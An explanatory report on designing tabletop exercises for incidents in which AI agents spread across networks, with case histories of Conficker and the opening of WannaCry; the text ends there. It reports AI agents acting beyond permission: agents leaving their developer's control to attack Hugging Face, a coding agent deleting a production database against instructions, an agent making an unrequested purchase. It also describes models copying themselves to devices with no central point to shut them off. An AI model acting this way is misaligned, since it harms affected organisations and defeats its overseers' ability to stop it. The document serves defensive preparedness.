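# Tabletop exercises for incidents in which AI agents spread across networks

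## What are spreading AI agents, and what is a tabletop exercise?

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say how they would respond to an invented incident, without touching any real systems. Companies, hospitals and governments hold these exercises to find out, before an emergency, whether their plans would work and whether their staff know what to do. Cyberattacks are a common subject, and planners now have a new kind to consider, in which AI agents spread across networks. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

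Incidents roughly like this have begun to happen. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally went onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026). Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lists several more in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026): OpenAI's agents also hacked government sites, Anthropic's Claude hacked the systems of four companies, and Google's Gemini hacked three. Whether any of these agents "spread" depends on the meaning of the word, which people use for situations that call for quite different responses.

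### Hosts, worms and agents

A host is one computer, real or virtual, on a network. A receptionist's laptop is a host, and so is a virtual machine that a company rents from a cloud provider. A worm is software that copies itself from host to host without a person's help; WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017, is the standard example. An industrial-control standard, which IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces, has the worm passing "a complete working version of itself onto other hosts on a network". A virus, by contrast, has to attach itself to a program or file and travel with it, a distinction that IEEE's *Worm* sets out. (Writers on viruses sometimes call that file the "host". Here the word always means a computer.)

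Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to repair a piece of software. The agent reads the code, changes a line, runs the tests, sees one fail and tries something else, and the programmer looks only at the result. An ordinary program passes text to the model, carries out whatever action the model's answer calls for, and passes back what happened. The computer scientist Cal Newport says that people who talk about AI "going rogue" mean one very specific type of system, and he finds the explanation of agent "swarms" (many agents running at once) "relatively mundane" (Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*). The mundane explanation is useful to a responder because the program runs on one machine, the model often runs on another, and the agent stops if somebody cuts the connection between them.

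### Where the model runs

So the thing to establish early in an incident is where the model is running, because that largely decides who can switch it off.

A worm can use an AI model to choose its next step, while older worms follow a route fixed in advance. WannaCry, for example, depended on one known flaw, so one patch could block it. *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company Qi An Xin, as saying that an AI worm can take in its surroundings and adjust. Wang expects defences that match files against known signatures to do poorly against it. He wants defenders to watch behaviour instead, and to investigate when a device keeps scanning its neighbours or downloads a very large model file.

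If such a worm consults a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider can see the requests and may be able to stop the worm by closing the account. Every copy would lose its guidance at once, though the copies would remain on the infected hosts. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes commercial models as a chokepoint. An open model, which anybody can download and run, removes the chokepoint, but the attacker still has to pay for computing power. Lee thinks that either way, defenders gain "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's command). This control may be weaker in practice than in theory, because Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen malicious users run into Claude's safeguards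 and move to open models.

A worm that people wrote with an AI model's help, like the one researchers at the firm Calif built against WeChat accounts, is an ordinary worm for responders rather than a spreading AI agent. Cutting off the model that helped write it does nothing to stop it.

The Hugging Face intrusion was different because the agents acted on another organisation's systems while still running on their developer's. In such a case, the developer can stop all the agents at the source if it knows what they are doing, though this does not undo the changes they have already made. The victim sees hostile connections arriving but may not know which company to contact.

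*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports opposing views on whether the largest models could escape from their developer's computers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a deployed frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, puts the chance that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild at zero, because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers", which exist essentially only in data centres. Tait's argument is much stronger for household and office computers, since some frontier models probably have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves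 onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). But his argument does not rule out a copy running in someone else's data centre, where the developer could not switch it off and would have to ask the data centre's operator to do so.

The third situation, in which a model copies itself to new machines, becomes plausible with small open models, because anyone can download them and no company controls where they run. In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that such models could already manage many of the separate steps of copying themselves onto cheap household devices but could not complete the whole process. They expected models to be able to do so by the end of the year. "A replicator like this would be challenging to shut down," the company wrote, because it has "no centralized point to shut off" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*,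 2026).

Because there is nobody at the source to call, internet service providers, device makers and millions of owners have to respond. Anthropic suggests that internet providers look for telltale traffic, collect samples of the software, isolate devices once they have confirmed an infection, and tell the owners to clean them up, as 张 recounts. They would have some time to do this, since Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double only every few days, by Nolan's account. At one doubling every three days, an outbreak would take about a month to grow from a thousand devices to a million. That is slow for a worm, but it would still leave little time for organisations that have never worked together to coordinate.

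### How serious is the threat?

Two laboratory studies show that AI-driven software can copy itself. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated, inside an isolated network, a worm that uses a freely available AI model to adapt as it spreads, which Mogensen described in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (2026). At Fudan University in Shanghai, 11 of the 32 AI models that Xudong Pan and colleagues tested copied themselves, according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Neither study establishes how far such software would spread on networks whose owners are defending them.

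The public argument has mostly been about a much larger claim. Sabin reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet through a persistent botnet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many security specialists did not believe it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it "is not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify pointed out to Sabin that the internet runs on many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean operationally, which is also a good question for anyone writing an exercise.

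Some of the disbelief rests on the view that defenders already know what to do. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor what agents do, limit their permissions, detect anomalies and build stronger safeguards around them, with some loss of speed and capability. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, goes further, arguing that existing defences can prevent even the fastest attacks imaginable without AI. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne takes the 2026 intrusions seriously but still complains that people are using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments".

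Some reply that an attack can fall far short of Amodei's scenario and still be a disaster. Rahul Madduluri of the firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson, security chief at Ivanti, thinks that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions would be disruptive even if they weren't clever. Others reply that existing defences often aren't used. The head of the security start-up RunSybil notes that many organisations have more known weaknesses than they can fix, and Wang observes that cheap household devices ship with default passwords and go years without updates (both in 张).

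Much of the disagreement goes away here, because the sceptics and the worried can both be right: the sceptics are talking about what good practice can achieve, and the worried about how much of it is in place. Several of the former officials who reject the apocalyptic version also think the 2026 intrusions happened because industry and regulators failed to use measures they already had.

Anthropic's work on small devices drew a narrower objection. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of Rocky Linux, noted that the researchers had used their own software to launch the models, told the models to spread, and left the target machines without a login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and even then it had not shown what the headlines promised. His criticism of the headlines is fair, but it does less to weaken the forecast, which is based on how quickly small models have been improving.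 That trend is still weaker evidence than a demonstration would be. Wang does not think the long-term warning is alarmist, but in October he saw very limited scope for such worms to spread and no need yet to treat them as a serious threat.

People also disagree about the word "rogue". Desai argues in Mapping Ignorance that only humans go rogue. He says the word suggests that the companies that made the agents couldn't control them, when those companies could have specified what the software was allowed to do and shouldn't be surprised by what happened when they didn't. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents gives him some support, because the agents were taking part in a hacking test for which someone had chosen to turn off the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The best counterargument involves small open models. Safety researchers worry about copies running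 in places their creators don't know about. No company controls those copies, so Desai's criticism of companies for neglecting their controls doesn't apply. Even then, a person may have released the model on purpose. Bill Gates has said that he worries more about people attacking with AI than about AI slipping out of control.

The term an exercise uses for the agents affects how participants respond. Participants who hear "rogue AI" will tend to plan a fight against software, whereas if they hear that a named company's agents are inside their network, somebody will probably ask how to contact that company.

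### The parts of an exercise

The US standards agency's glossary describes a discussion-based exercise as one in which people with roles in a particular emergency plan meet, and a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions about it (NIST's *tabletop materials*). For example, the managers of a hospital group might spend a morning discussing what they would do if an AI agent had entered their appointment system.

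The participants bring a playbook, which is a response plan, written in advance, that lists who does what and in which order. In their playbook, the night engineer might disconnect the affected server, then call the duty manager, then call the software supplier. An inject is new information that the facilitator gives participants during the exercise to force a decision. For example, halfway through the morning the facilitator could announce that the same agent has appeared in the pharmacy system, and that disconnecting it will delay the afternoon's prescriptions.

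A wargame is an exercise in which players' decisions change what happens next, often against an opposing side. For example, one team might play a hospital and another its attacker. If the hospital team hesitates over the pharmacy, the attacking team may get the patient records as well. Emergency managers in the United States use the word "game" for exercises that "explore the consequences of player decisions and actions", as State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* puts it. The term is a little broader than "wargame", since organisers may script those consequences beforehand or decide them during play, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*. FEMA has a separate class, operations-based exercises, in which staff actually make the calls and move the people and equipment.

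### How bad can the scenario be?

Whoever writes the scenario has to decide how much goes wrong. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a scale for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. They started from the problem that official definitions disagree. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the International AI Safety Report, there must be "no clear path to regaining control". When a coding agent deleted a company's production database against explicit instructions, that was arguably a loss of control under the European definition, but plainly not under the report's, since people regained control without difficulty.

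Stix and colleagues therefore rank events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm, and to halt the harm it has already set going). They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here, and so does the occasion when OpenAI's agent Operator, under instructions only to find the cheapest option, went ahead and bought it.
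- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The main example is human extinction.

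To draw the lines they use money as a stand-in for both measures. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion; the rest is inflation. Because the sums vary so widely, the scale is logarithmic. An event that costs *D* dollars scores

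100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

which puts $1.4 billion at 62 and $550 trillion, roughly the level of extinction, at 100. Each tenfold rise in cost adds about seven points. Damage of $200 billion, the low end of what Amodei described, would score about 77, well inside the Bounded range.

The researchers then reviewed 130 works by others and found 40 hypothetical scenarios of loss of control, but judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate their cost. Of those 12, eight were Bounded, four were Strict, and none was a Deviation. The least costly came to about $30 billion.

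Events in the Bounded range give exercise planners the most to work with, because a Deviation is over too quickly to need many organisations and a Strict event leaves participants nothing to decide. A scenario can also realistically begin as a Deviation and get worse. Stix and colleagues warn that events may cascade from one degree to the next, and that the moment when people lost control may be hard to identify.

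The scale has a weakness that matters particularly for spreading agents. The researchers had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, and every scenario scores the same on both. They acknowledge that the two can differ. A small model that copied itself slowly across television boxes, did little damage and proved impossible to remove would be highly persistent but not severe. A scale based only on cost would class it as a Deviation, along with events that are easy to contain.

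## How are cyber exercises built, and what can they show?

Exercise planners usually begin with something they want to find out about their own organisation, such as whether the night staff could disconnect a server without waiting for a manager. They then invent a scenario in which that would matter.

Two American guides describe the procedure. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), from the federal emergency agency FEMA, is a general manual for rehearsing any kind of emergency. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the standards agency NIST, covers computer emergencies inside a single organisation. This limits its use for incidents involving AI agents, because a company could follow the guide fully and never practise calling the AI developer whose agents were on its network.

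Both guides are fairly old. FEMA released the current edition of its manual on 5 February 2020, according to its *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020). It reviews the manual every six years or as needed, so a review fell due in 2026. A FEMA notice in the Federal Register (2026) that June, about extending the programme's reporting forms, did not mention a new edition. The NIST guide dates from September 2006, and its advice about people has aged better than its checklist, which advises planners to back up their files on a CD-ROM or a USB stick.

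### Objectives before scenario

FEMA wants each objective to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In the manual's example, staff in the fictional Central City must write and send out a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing about a chemical spill. An evaluator can time that, but would have no clear standard for judging an objective such as "improve communication".

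The planners also decide how they will measure performance. FEMA uses "capability targets", in which an organisation sets itself a task, a scale and a time limit. A hospital group worried about AI agents might aim to disconnect the affected servers at three hospitals within thirty minutes of the first alarm. If the staff finish in time at two hospitals but take two hours at the third, the group knows to examine what caused the delay there.

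The planners write the scenario only after that. It should be plausible and hard enough that participants might not meet the objectives. For exercises in which staff act in real time, FEMA also recommends a "ground truth" document listing the details that must stay the same throughout. In an exercise about spreading agents, that document would have to specify where the model is running and who can switch it off. Participants are bound to ask, and if two organisers improvise different answers, participants will be responding to different incidents.

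### Who takes part

Grance and colleagues recommend eventually including everyone who has duties under the plan, but starting with separate sessions for senior managers and technical staff, because their responsibilities differ. Sessions typically last two to four hours for managers and two to eight for technical staff. The two groups then hold a joint exercise to check that they can work together. When the scenario involves AI agents, the joint exercise may be the most revealing, because engineers know how to cut a connection but managers have to accept the consequences.

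The NIST guide also recommends training people in the plan before they take part in an exercise. Without that training, the discussion may reveal little except that participants haven't read the plan. Preparation usually starts at least a month before a simple tabletop and at least three months before a large one.

Some of the organisations that would matter most in a real incident will not take part in the exercise. In larger exercises, FEMA uses a simulation cell, a group of organisers who send messages on behalf of the absent agencies and companies. This keeps the exercise moving but limits what anyone can learn from it. If an organiser plays the AI developer, the exercise can show whether participants would think of calling the developer, but not how long the real company would take to answer or whether it would agree to stop its agents.

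### One inject, worked through

Large exercises run from a master list of injects. Each entry gives the sender, the recipient, the time and the action the organisers expect the recipient to take.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held a national exercise in April 2024 that provides a usable scenario. In CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), fictional attackers called the NS9 Snakes got into organisations' cloud accounts, partly because the organisations had managed access badly. The food industry suffered most. According to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, deliveries slowed and payments failed at grocery shops, and media reports of the delays confused the public.

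An inject based on this scenario could be a message telling a grocery chain's security team that an unknown user has administrator rights in the company's cloud account. The shops are open, and some of their payment systems depend on that account. The team must decide who will investigate, and whether to lock the account immediately, which would stop more payments, or keep trading until it knows more.

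Suppose the team calls its cloud provider and waits to hear which data the intruder has seen. The provider is unlikely to know. CISA reported that many customers in the exercise were surprised by how little cloud providers can see of what customers keep in their accounts. Providers design their services that way for privacy, so customers have to detect and investigate intrusions largely by themselves. If the team keeps waiting, an organiser can send a contingency inject, an extra message held back for players who have not done what the organisers expected. Here it might be an email from the provider explaining that it cannot see the data.

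The evaluator records when the message arrived, who decided what to do about the account, whether that person had the authority under the plan, when the team called the provider, and what the team expected to hear. The evaluator doesn't need to judge whether locking the account was correct. The most useful note might be that the team lost forty minutes because it had relied on the provider to investigate when it wrote its plan.

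In Cyber Storm, players receive injects at their normal workplaces and reply through their normal channels, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX Fact Sheet* (2024). A tabletop needs only a facilitator to read the injects aloud and a colleague to take notes. FEMA says the facilitator should be experienced, encourage everyone to contribute, and remind them that nobody is at fault for a decision. Otherwise, an engineer who knows that the backup system has never worked may not say so in front of the chief executive.

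### From notes to repairs

As soon as play ends, the participants meet to discuss what went well and what went badly. Emergency managers call this meeting a hotwash. The organisers hold a separate debrief. The evaluators then compare what people did with what they should have done under the plans.

In FEMA's method, evaluators first reconstruct who did what, and when. Then they look for the underlying cause of each problem, asking whether each explanation has a cause of its own. The grocery chain's team waited because it misunderstood the provider's role. It may have misunderstood the role because whoever signed the cloud contract never showed the terms to whoever wrote the response plan. Training the team would not get contract terms to the people who write the plan, so the same problem would recur with the next supplier.

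The after-action report records what the exercise revealed and what the organisation should change. Managers and participants discuss a draft and agree on an improvement plan that gives every change an owner and a deadline. FEMA expects somebody to track each change until it is complete and to check that it worked, which may take another exercise.

In the manual's example of a good repair, Central City has found that the organisations that respond to chemical spills are confused about their roles, so it will hold a seminar. The deadline for planning the seminar is 1 September, two weeks before the deadline for deciding whom to invite. Even if the dates were in the right order, holding the seminar would show only that people had heard their roles explained, not that they could carry them out.

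### Talking, simulating and attacking

In a tabletop, participants say what they would do, and they can be wrong. Other types of exercise cost more but come closer to showing what people actually do. In FEMA's scheme, a drill checks a single function, such as whether the alarm reaches the duty manager. In a functional exercise, staff respond to a simulated emergency in real time. A full-scale exercise involves physically moving people and equipment.

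Cyber Storm is a functional exercise. The 2024 edition involved more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations, including 35 federal departments and agencies and more than 100 private organisations. Thirteen states and 11 partner countries also played or observed. CISA directed the three days of play from its headquarters in Virginia. The agency planned the next edition for autumn 2026, with about 2,000 participants. In its announcement, which HSToday reprinted, CISA calls Cyber Storm "full-scale", but the exercise never touches live systems, so it isn't full-scale in FEMA's sense.

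Before the 2024 Cyber Storm exercise, CISA held three seminars and three tabletops to introduce participants to the rules and to federal guidance. FEMA recommends this order more generally, starting with discussion and building each exercise on an earlier one. The order makes sense for AI agents too, because there is little point in timing how fast a company can call an AI developer if nobody has decided who should make the call.

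One of the eight findings from 2024 was that participants did not understand well how the federal government coordinates its response to a major cyber incident. A tabletop could have uncovered the same confusion, but the functional exercise also made it possible to see whether people passed on information while they were busy with attacks on their own organisations.

In Locked Shields, organised by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, national teams defend simulated networks against a live attacking team, which makes it closer to a wargame than Cyber Storm is. GridEx rehearses cyber and physical attacks on the North American electricity grid and includes a separate discussion for executives. Cyber Europe, run by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, concentrates on cooperation between countries. A planner would learn the most about technical containment from Locked Shields, but Cyber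 Europe would be more useful for learning who calls whom across a border.

The most direct method is red-teaming, which means attacking an organisation's real defences with its permission. CISA did this to two organisations, and Starks (2026) reported the results in August in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*. The attackers got into both. Staff at a water facility quickly detected the intrusion, isolated it and stopped it from going further. At a government organisation, the security tools raised alerts but nobody acted on them.

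A tabletop probably could not have revealed that second result. If asked about an alert, the staff would presumably have said, sincerely, that they would investigate it. The simulated attack, however, could not show whether the water company's directors would have shut down a pump or left an intruder connected to it, because the staff stopped the attack before the directors had to choose.

Grance and colleagues also distinguish exercises, which check plans and people, from tests, which check equipment against a measurable standard. An organisation might test whether a system survives a power cut, or whether a chain of phone calls reaches everybody within a set time. In an incident involving AI agents, an exercise could establish who believes they have the authority to disconnect a data centre's customers, but it would take a test to find out whether the disconnection would work and what else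 would stop working with it.

### Do exercises improve later performance?

*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans alone are not enough. A plan nobody has practised may fail, but it is harder to establish whether practising it improves the response to a real attack.

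The claims made about Cyber Storm rest largely on what participants say. In the announcement that HSToday reprinted, a state agency representative says the exercise improved the agency's posture "tenfold", without saying what increased by that much. Another participant values the relationships the exercise created. This is more believable, since Cyber Storm is where many participants first meet the people they would have to work with in a crisis. But these relationships don't show that participants would respond faster.

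CISA's after-action report lists stronger preparedness among the exercise's achievements. Its data come from observation during play, questionnaires, debriefs and meetings afterwards. These are reasonable ways to learn what went wrong in the exercise, but they cannot show what participants did in later incidents or what they would have done without the exercise. That would require comparing organisations that took part with similar ones that did not. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because an organisation willing to spend three days on an exercise is probably already better run than average.

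CISA's simulated attacks come closer to the right kind of measurement because they record what defenders did rather than what they said they would do. But two organisations from different sectors are far too few to show whether exercises help. The water facility may have done better because it practised more, or because it had better staff or a simpler network.

A real breach provides some indirect evidence. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* reports that CISA investigated an intrusion at a federal agency and found that the agency had never tested its response plan, which was out of date. Without clear procedures, the agency was slow to bring in outside help. A tabletop is good at finding this kind of fault, because a facilitator only has to ask how the outside experts would get access. Following existing rules should also have exposed it, since the guide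 by Grance and colleagues had noted in 2006 that federal agencies must exercise or test their incident response at least once a year.

Still, the case shows only that a lack of testing coincided with a delay. An exercise might have exposed the problem without leading anyone to fix it. The attackers also got in through a known flaw that the agency had not patched, so rehearsing the response might have shortened the incident but would not have prevented it.

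The case for exercises therefore rests mainly on an inference. Exercises uncover the kinds of faults that have caused trouble in real incidents, so organisations that repair those faults should handle incidents better. This reasoning is sensible, but it provides no estimate of how much better, and it holds only if organisations make the repairs.

### What critics object to

A common objection is that the participants are few and unrepresentative. A dozen managers in a conference room are not a representative sample of managers, and even Cyber Storm drew on organisations willing to take part. Adding people does not fully solve the problem, because 2,200 people working through a scenario together still produce only one run of it. The outcome might have been different if one well-connected official had been on holiday or an inject had arrived an hour later, and nobody can tell how different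 without running the exercise again.

A second objection is that organisers build the lesson into the scenario. The manuals partly support this. FEMA says the master list of injects ensures that "necessary events happen so that all objectives are met", and organisers use contingency injects to push players back towards the expected decisions. An exercise run this way is unlikely to show that the organisers were worried about the wrong thing.

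Planners determine the subject of an exercise's findings, but often not their content. Cyber Storm's planners chose an attack on cloud accounts, so the report was certain to discuss cloud security. That choice did not guarantee the finding that customers misunderstood what their providers could see. The exercise could not establish that cloud accounts deserved more attention than some other weakness, because the planners had settled that in advance.

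If a scenario opens with AI agents that no provider can switch off, participants will end up discussing whether to disconnect networks. They may learn that nobody knows who could give the order, which is useful, but the exercise is not evidence that such agents are likely to appear. The same caution applies to the exercises about AI emergencies that RAND has run with officials and to those that CISA has run with AI companies.

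Policy recommendations need even more caution. *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's after-action report on a tabletop about an attack by a foreign state, recommends harmonising cybersecurity regulations and dealing with the risk of relying on too few technology suppliers. A tabletop can show that participants find the present rules confusing, but not that harmonised rules would have reduced the damage, because no one in the exercise tried them. The report does list some questions that the exercise was not designed to answer.

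The third objection, that organisations do not carry out their improvement plans, is the most damaging, because the benefit of an exercise depends on fixing the problems it reveals. Cyber Storm, a series of exercises that began in 2006, gives some reason for concern. The government first published its national plan for responding to cyber incidents in 2016, but participants in the ninth exercise, in 2024, still did not understand well how federal coordination was supposed to work. Some of the confusion may have come from organisations that were new to the series, but the exercises had evidently not been enough to resolve it.

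Governments can also meet a requirement to submit an improvement plan without carrying out the plan. Some FEMA grants require recipients to submit these plans and other documents from the exercise programme, including after-action reports. In the Federal Register, FEMA estimates that state, local and tribal governments spend 14,458 hours a year on 471 submissions, or about 31 hours each.

Defenders of exercises reply that the critics apply the wrong standard, because an exercise is meant to find gaps and does not have to predict how a real incident will end. The size of the group matters much less for finding gaps. If a facilitator asks who can authorise disconnecting the payment system, and the plan names someone who left two years ago, one small meeting is enough to prove that the plan is wrong.

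This defence seems right, though it covers less than exercise reports often claim. Some apparent gaps come from the exercise itself, for example when the one employee who knows the answer isn't in the room. FEMA has evaluators ask both whether the plans support the task and whether the players know the plans, because the two faults need different repairs. The defence also supports only findings of failure, because a team that stumbles has found something to fix, but success may reflect a good plan, an easy scenario or a facilitator who didn't press hard enough, and the after-action report may not show which.

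## What did Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya teach responders?

Real outbreaks can raise problems that the organisers of an exercise did not think of. Good records exist of what responders decided during three computer worm outbreaks and how those decisions turned out. Conficker infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, WannaCry disrupted English hospitals in May 2017, and NotPetya crippled the world's largest shipping carrier a month later. None of the worms used AI, but responders to each had to contain software that was spreading by itself, often before they had settled who was in charge.

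### Conficker and the race for its addresses

On 23 October 2008, four weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm used. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. The worm spread fast. On 20 November 2008, a monitoring system at the research institute SRI International was recording break-in attempts from about 3,000 infected computers an hour, only slightly above the usual level. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000.

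An infected computer did nothing obvious. Each day it generated a list of 250 domain names (internet addresses such as example.com) and checked them for new instructions from the worm's author, who needed to register only one. But analysts soon discovered how the worm generated its lists, so they could calculate the names for days to come and keep the author from using them by registering them first. They could not use the names to send their own instructions, because the worm accepted only those that carried the author's digital signature.

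Researchers had tried this before, in late 2008, when the firm FireEye registered the domain names that another network of hijacked computers, Srizbi, was about to use. This kept the criminals out for about two weeks, but they regained control when FireEye could no longer afford to continue.

The work against Conficker nearly ended the same way. A company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money. On 28 January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology by a member of ICANN's security staff, describes the arrangement as placing an "unreasonable and precarious burden" on one person.

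The people who could relieve that burden were gathering in Atlanta for a conference on threats to the naming system. On 3 February ICANN's managers met security researchers, the FBI and the main registries, the organisations that run endings such as .com and .org. The three companies that ran the five endings used by the first version of the worm all agreed to block the names. ICANN waived its fees, which it had never been asked to do before, and promised to deal with the contract terms that hindered the registries. A second version of the worm also used the Chinese ending, .cn. Members of the group had expected difficulty there, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly after a public holiday.

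On 12 February Microsoft announced the working group and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. By then the group held every domain name that the worm would try over the next ten days.

The author responded within the week with a version that could receive updates without contacting the listed names, which researchers identified on 16 February. A much larger rewrite followed. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), from 1 April it would choose among 50,000 names a day across 110 endings. Most of those endings belonged to individual countries. Infected computers could also pass updates directly to one another.

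The group had less than three weeks to enlist the registries of more than a hundred countries. ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong or led to people without the authority to act. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Others wanted a court order before they would block a name, and Piscitello points out that even a day's delay is a problem when the list of names changes daily. The great majority of registries eventually cooperated.

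Meanwhile, on 10 and 17 March, the volunteers failed to register names on the shorter list, so more infected computers received the new version. Nearly a million computers ended up with it, even though the group had missed only two names, or three by another count in the same study, while registering hundreds a day for more than a month. Very few organisations work that accurately.

Newspapers and television programmes predicted a catastrophe for 1 April. The group had told reporters to expect nothing that day, and nothing happened. A week later the worm's author used the direct connections between infected computers, which no registry could block, to install software that sent spam and tricked owners into paying for fake virus protection. The author had set this software to remove itself on 3 May, and had released no further version by the time of the study.

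### What the working group achieved

Members of the group regard keeping the author from controlling the infected computers as their biggest success. They did this for the millions of computers with older versions, but the April episode showed that the author could still reach those with the new version.

It is also unclear how much harm the working group prevented. The Rendon Group observed that Conficker's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Publicity may have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned anything more ambitious than fraud. The Rendon Group's study relies on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed the draft, so it is better evidence of the difficulties they had than of the harm they prevented.

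Some of them called their attempt to clean up infected computers an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the older versions. The range is wide because researchers counted internet addresses, and a whole office may share one address. The newer version did decline, from more than a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 that December. The encyclopaedia article *Conficker worm* collects later counts, which put the total at about 400,000 computers in 2015 and 500,000 in 2019.

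The group knew where many of these computers were because it had pointed the domain names it registered at its own servers, which recorded the address of every infected computer that connected. Members pooled the records at the Georgia Institute of Technology because competing companies were willing to trust a university with them. Internet providers could have used the records to warn their customers, but members mostly approached providers through personal acquaintances, and several thought afterwards that they should have done it systematically. The group also could not clean the computers itself. Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar, who later led the group, complained that a law aimed at criminals, which banned running programs on other people's computers without permission, also stopped researchers from releasing software to disable the worm.

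Accounts of the US government's role differ somewhat. One member of the group described its contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Piscitello lists the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department among the organisations that monitored the worm and cooperated to contain it before the group formed. Both may be right, because the contacts were made through individuals. Officials joined the mailing lists and read what the researchers wrote but sent little back, and members of the government's own computer emergency team joined only in mid-March. However, the government had funded the SRI research that allowed the group to predict the domain names. In May 2009 President Obama cited "the disorganized response to Conficker" as a reason for reform, and members of the group took him to mean the federal agencies, not them.

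They did not agree on what they wanted from the government instead. Some wanted much closer cooperation, while others thought official leadership would have made it harder to work with other countries. Everyone who discussed the police's role said it had to be larger, because companies could contain the problem but not end it. By the time of the study, nobody had publicly identified the worm's author.

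The group also had no formal authority. Its members and the registries took down websites they could not verify as legitimate, with no regulator overseeing them. They occasionally took down a genuine site and gave it back when the owner complained. Inside the group, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," one member said, because people would have quit. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, too many to make decisions, and some suspected that the worm's author was reading it. The members split into smaller groups for jobs such as analysing the worm or registering domain names. Nearly all interviewees thought the split had been necessary, and some recommended doing it sooner.

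Most of the Conficker responders were volunteers with other jobs, and they wore themselves out. Their most common advice to their earlier selves was to prepare for a long effort. Several thought two to five paid staff would have helped a lot, since people with time to check the lists might have caught the missing names. The interviewer asked some of them whether they could have handled two worms of this size at once. One thought they would have found a way, and another said "no chance". A third believed this had already happened, and that the criminal program Zeus had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

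### WannaCry and its off switch

WannaCry locked the files on a computer and demanded a ransom. On Friday 12 May 2017 it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it hit the National Health Service particularly hard, though the attackers had not singled it out. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes the NHS response almost hour by hour.

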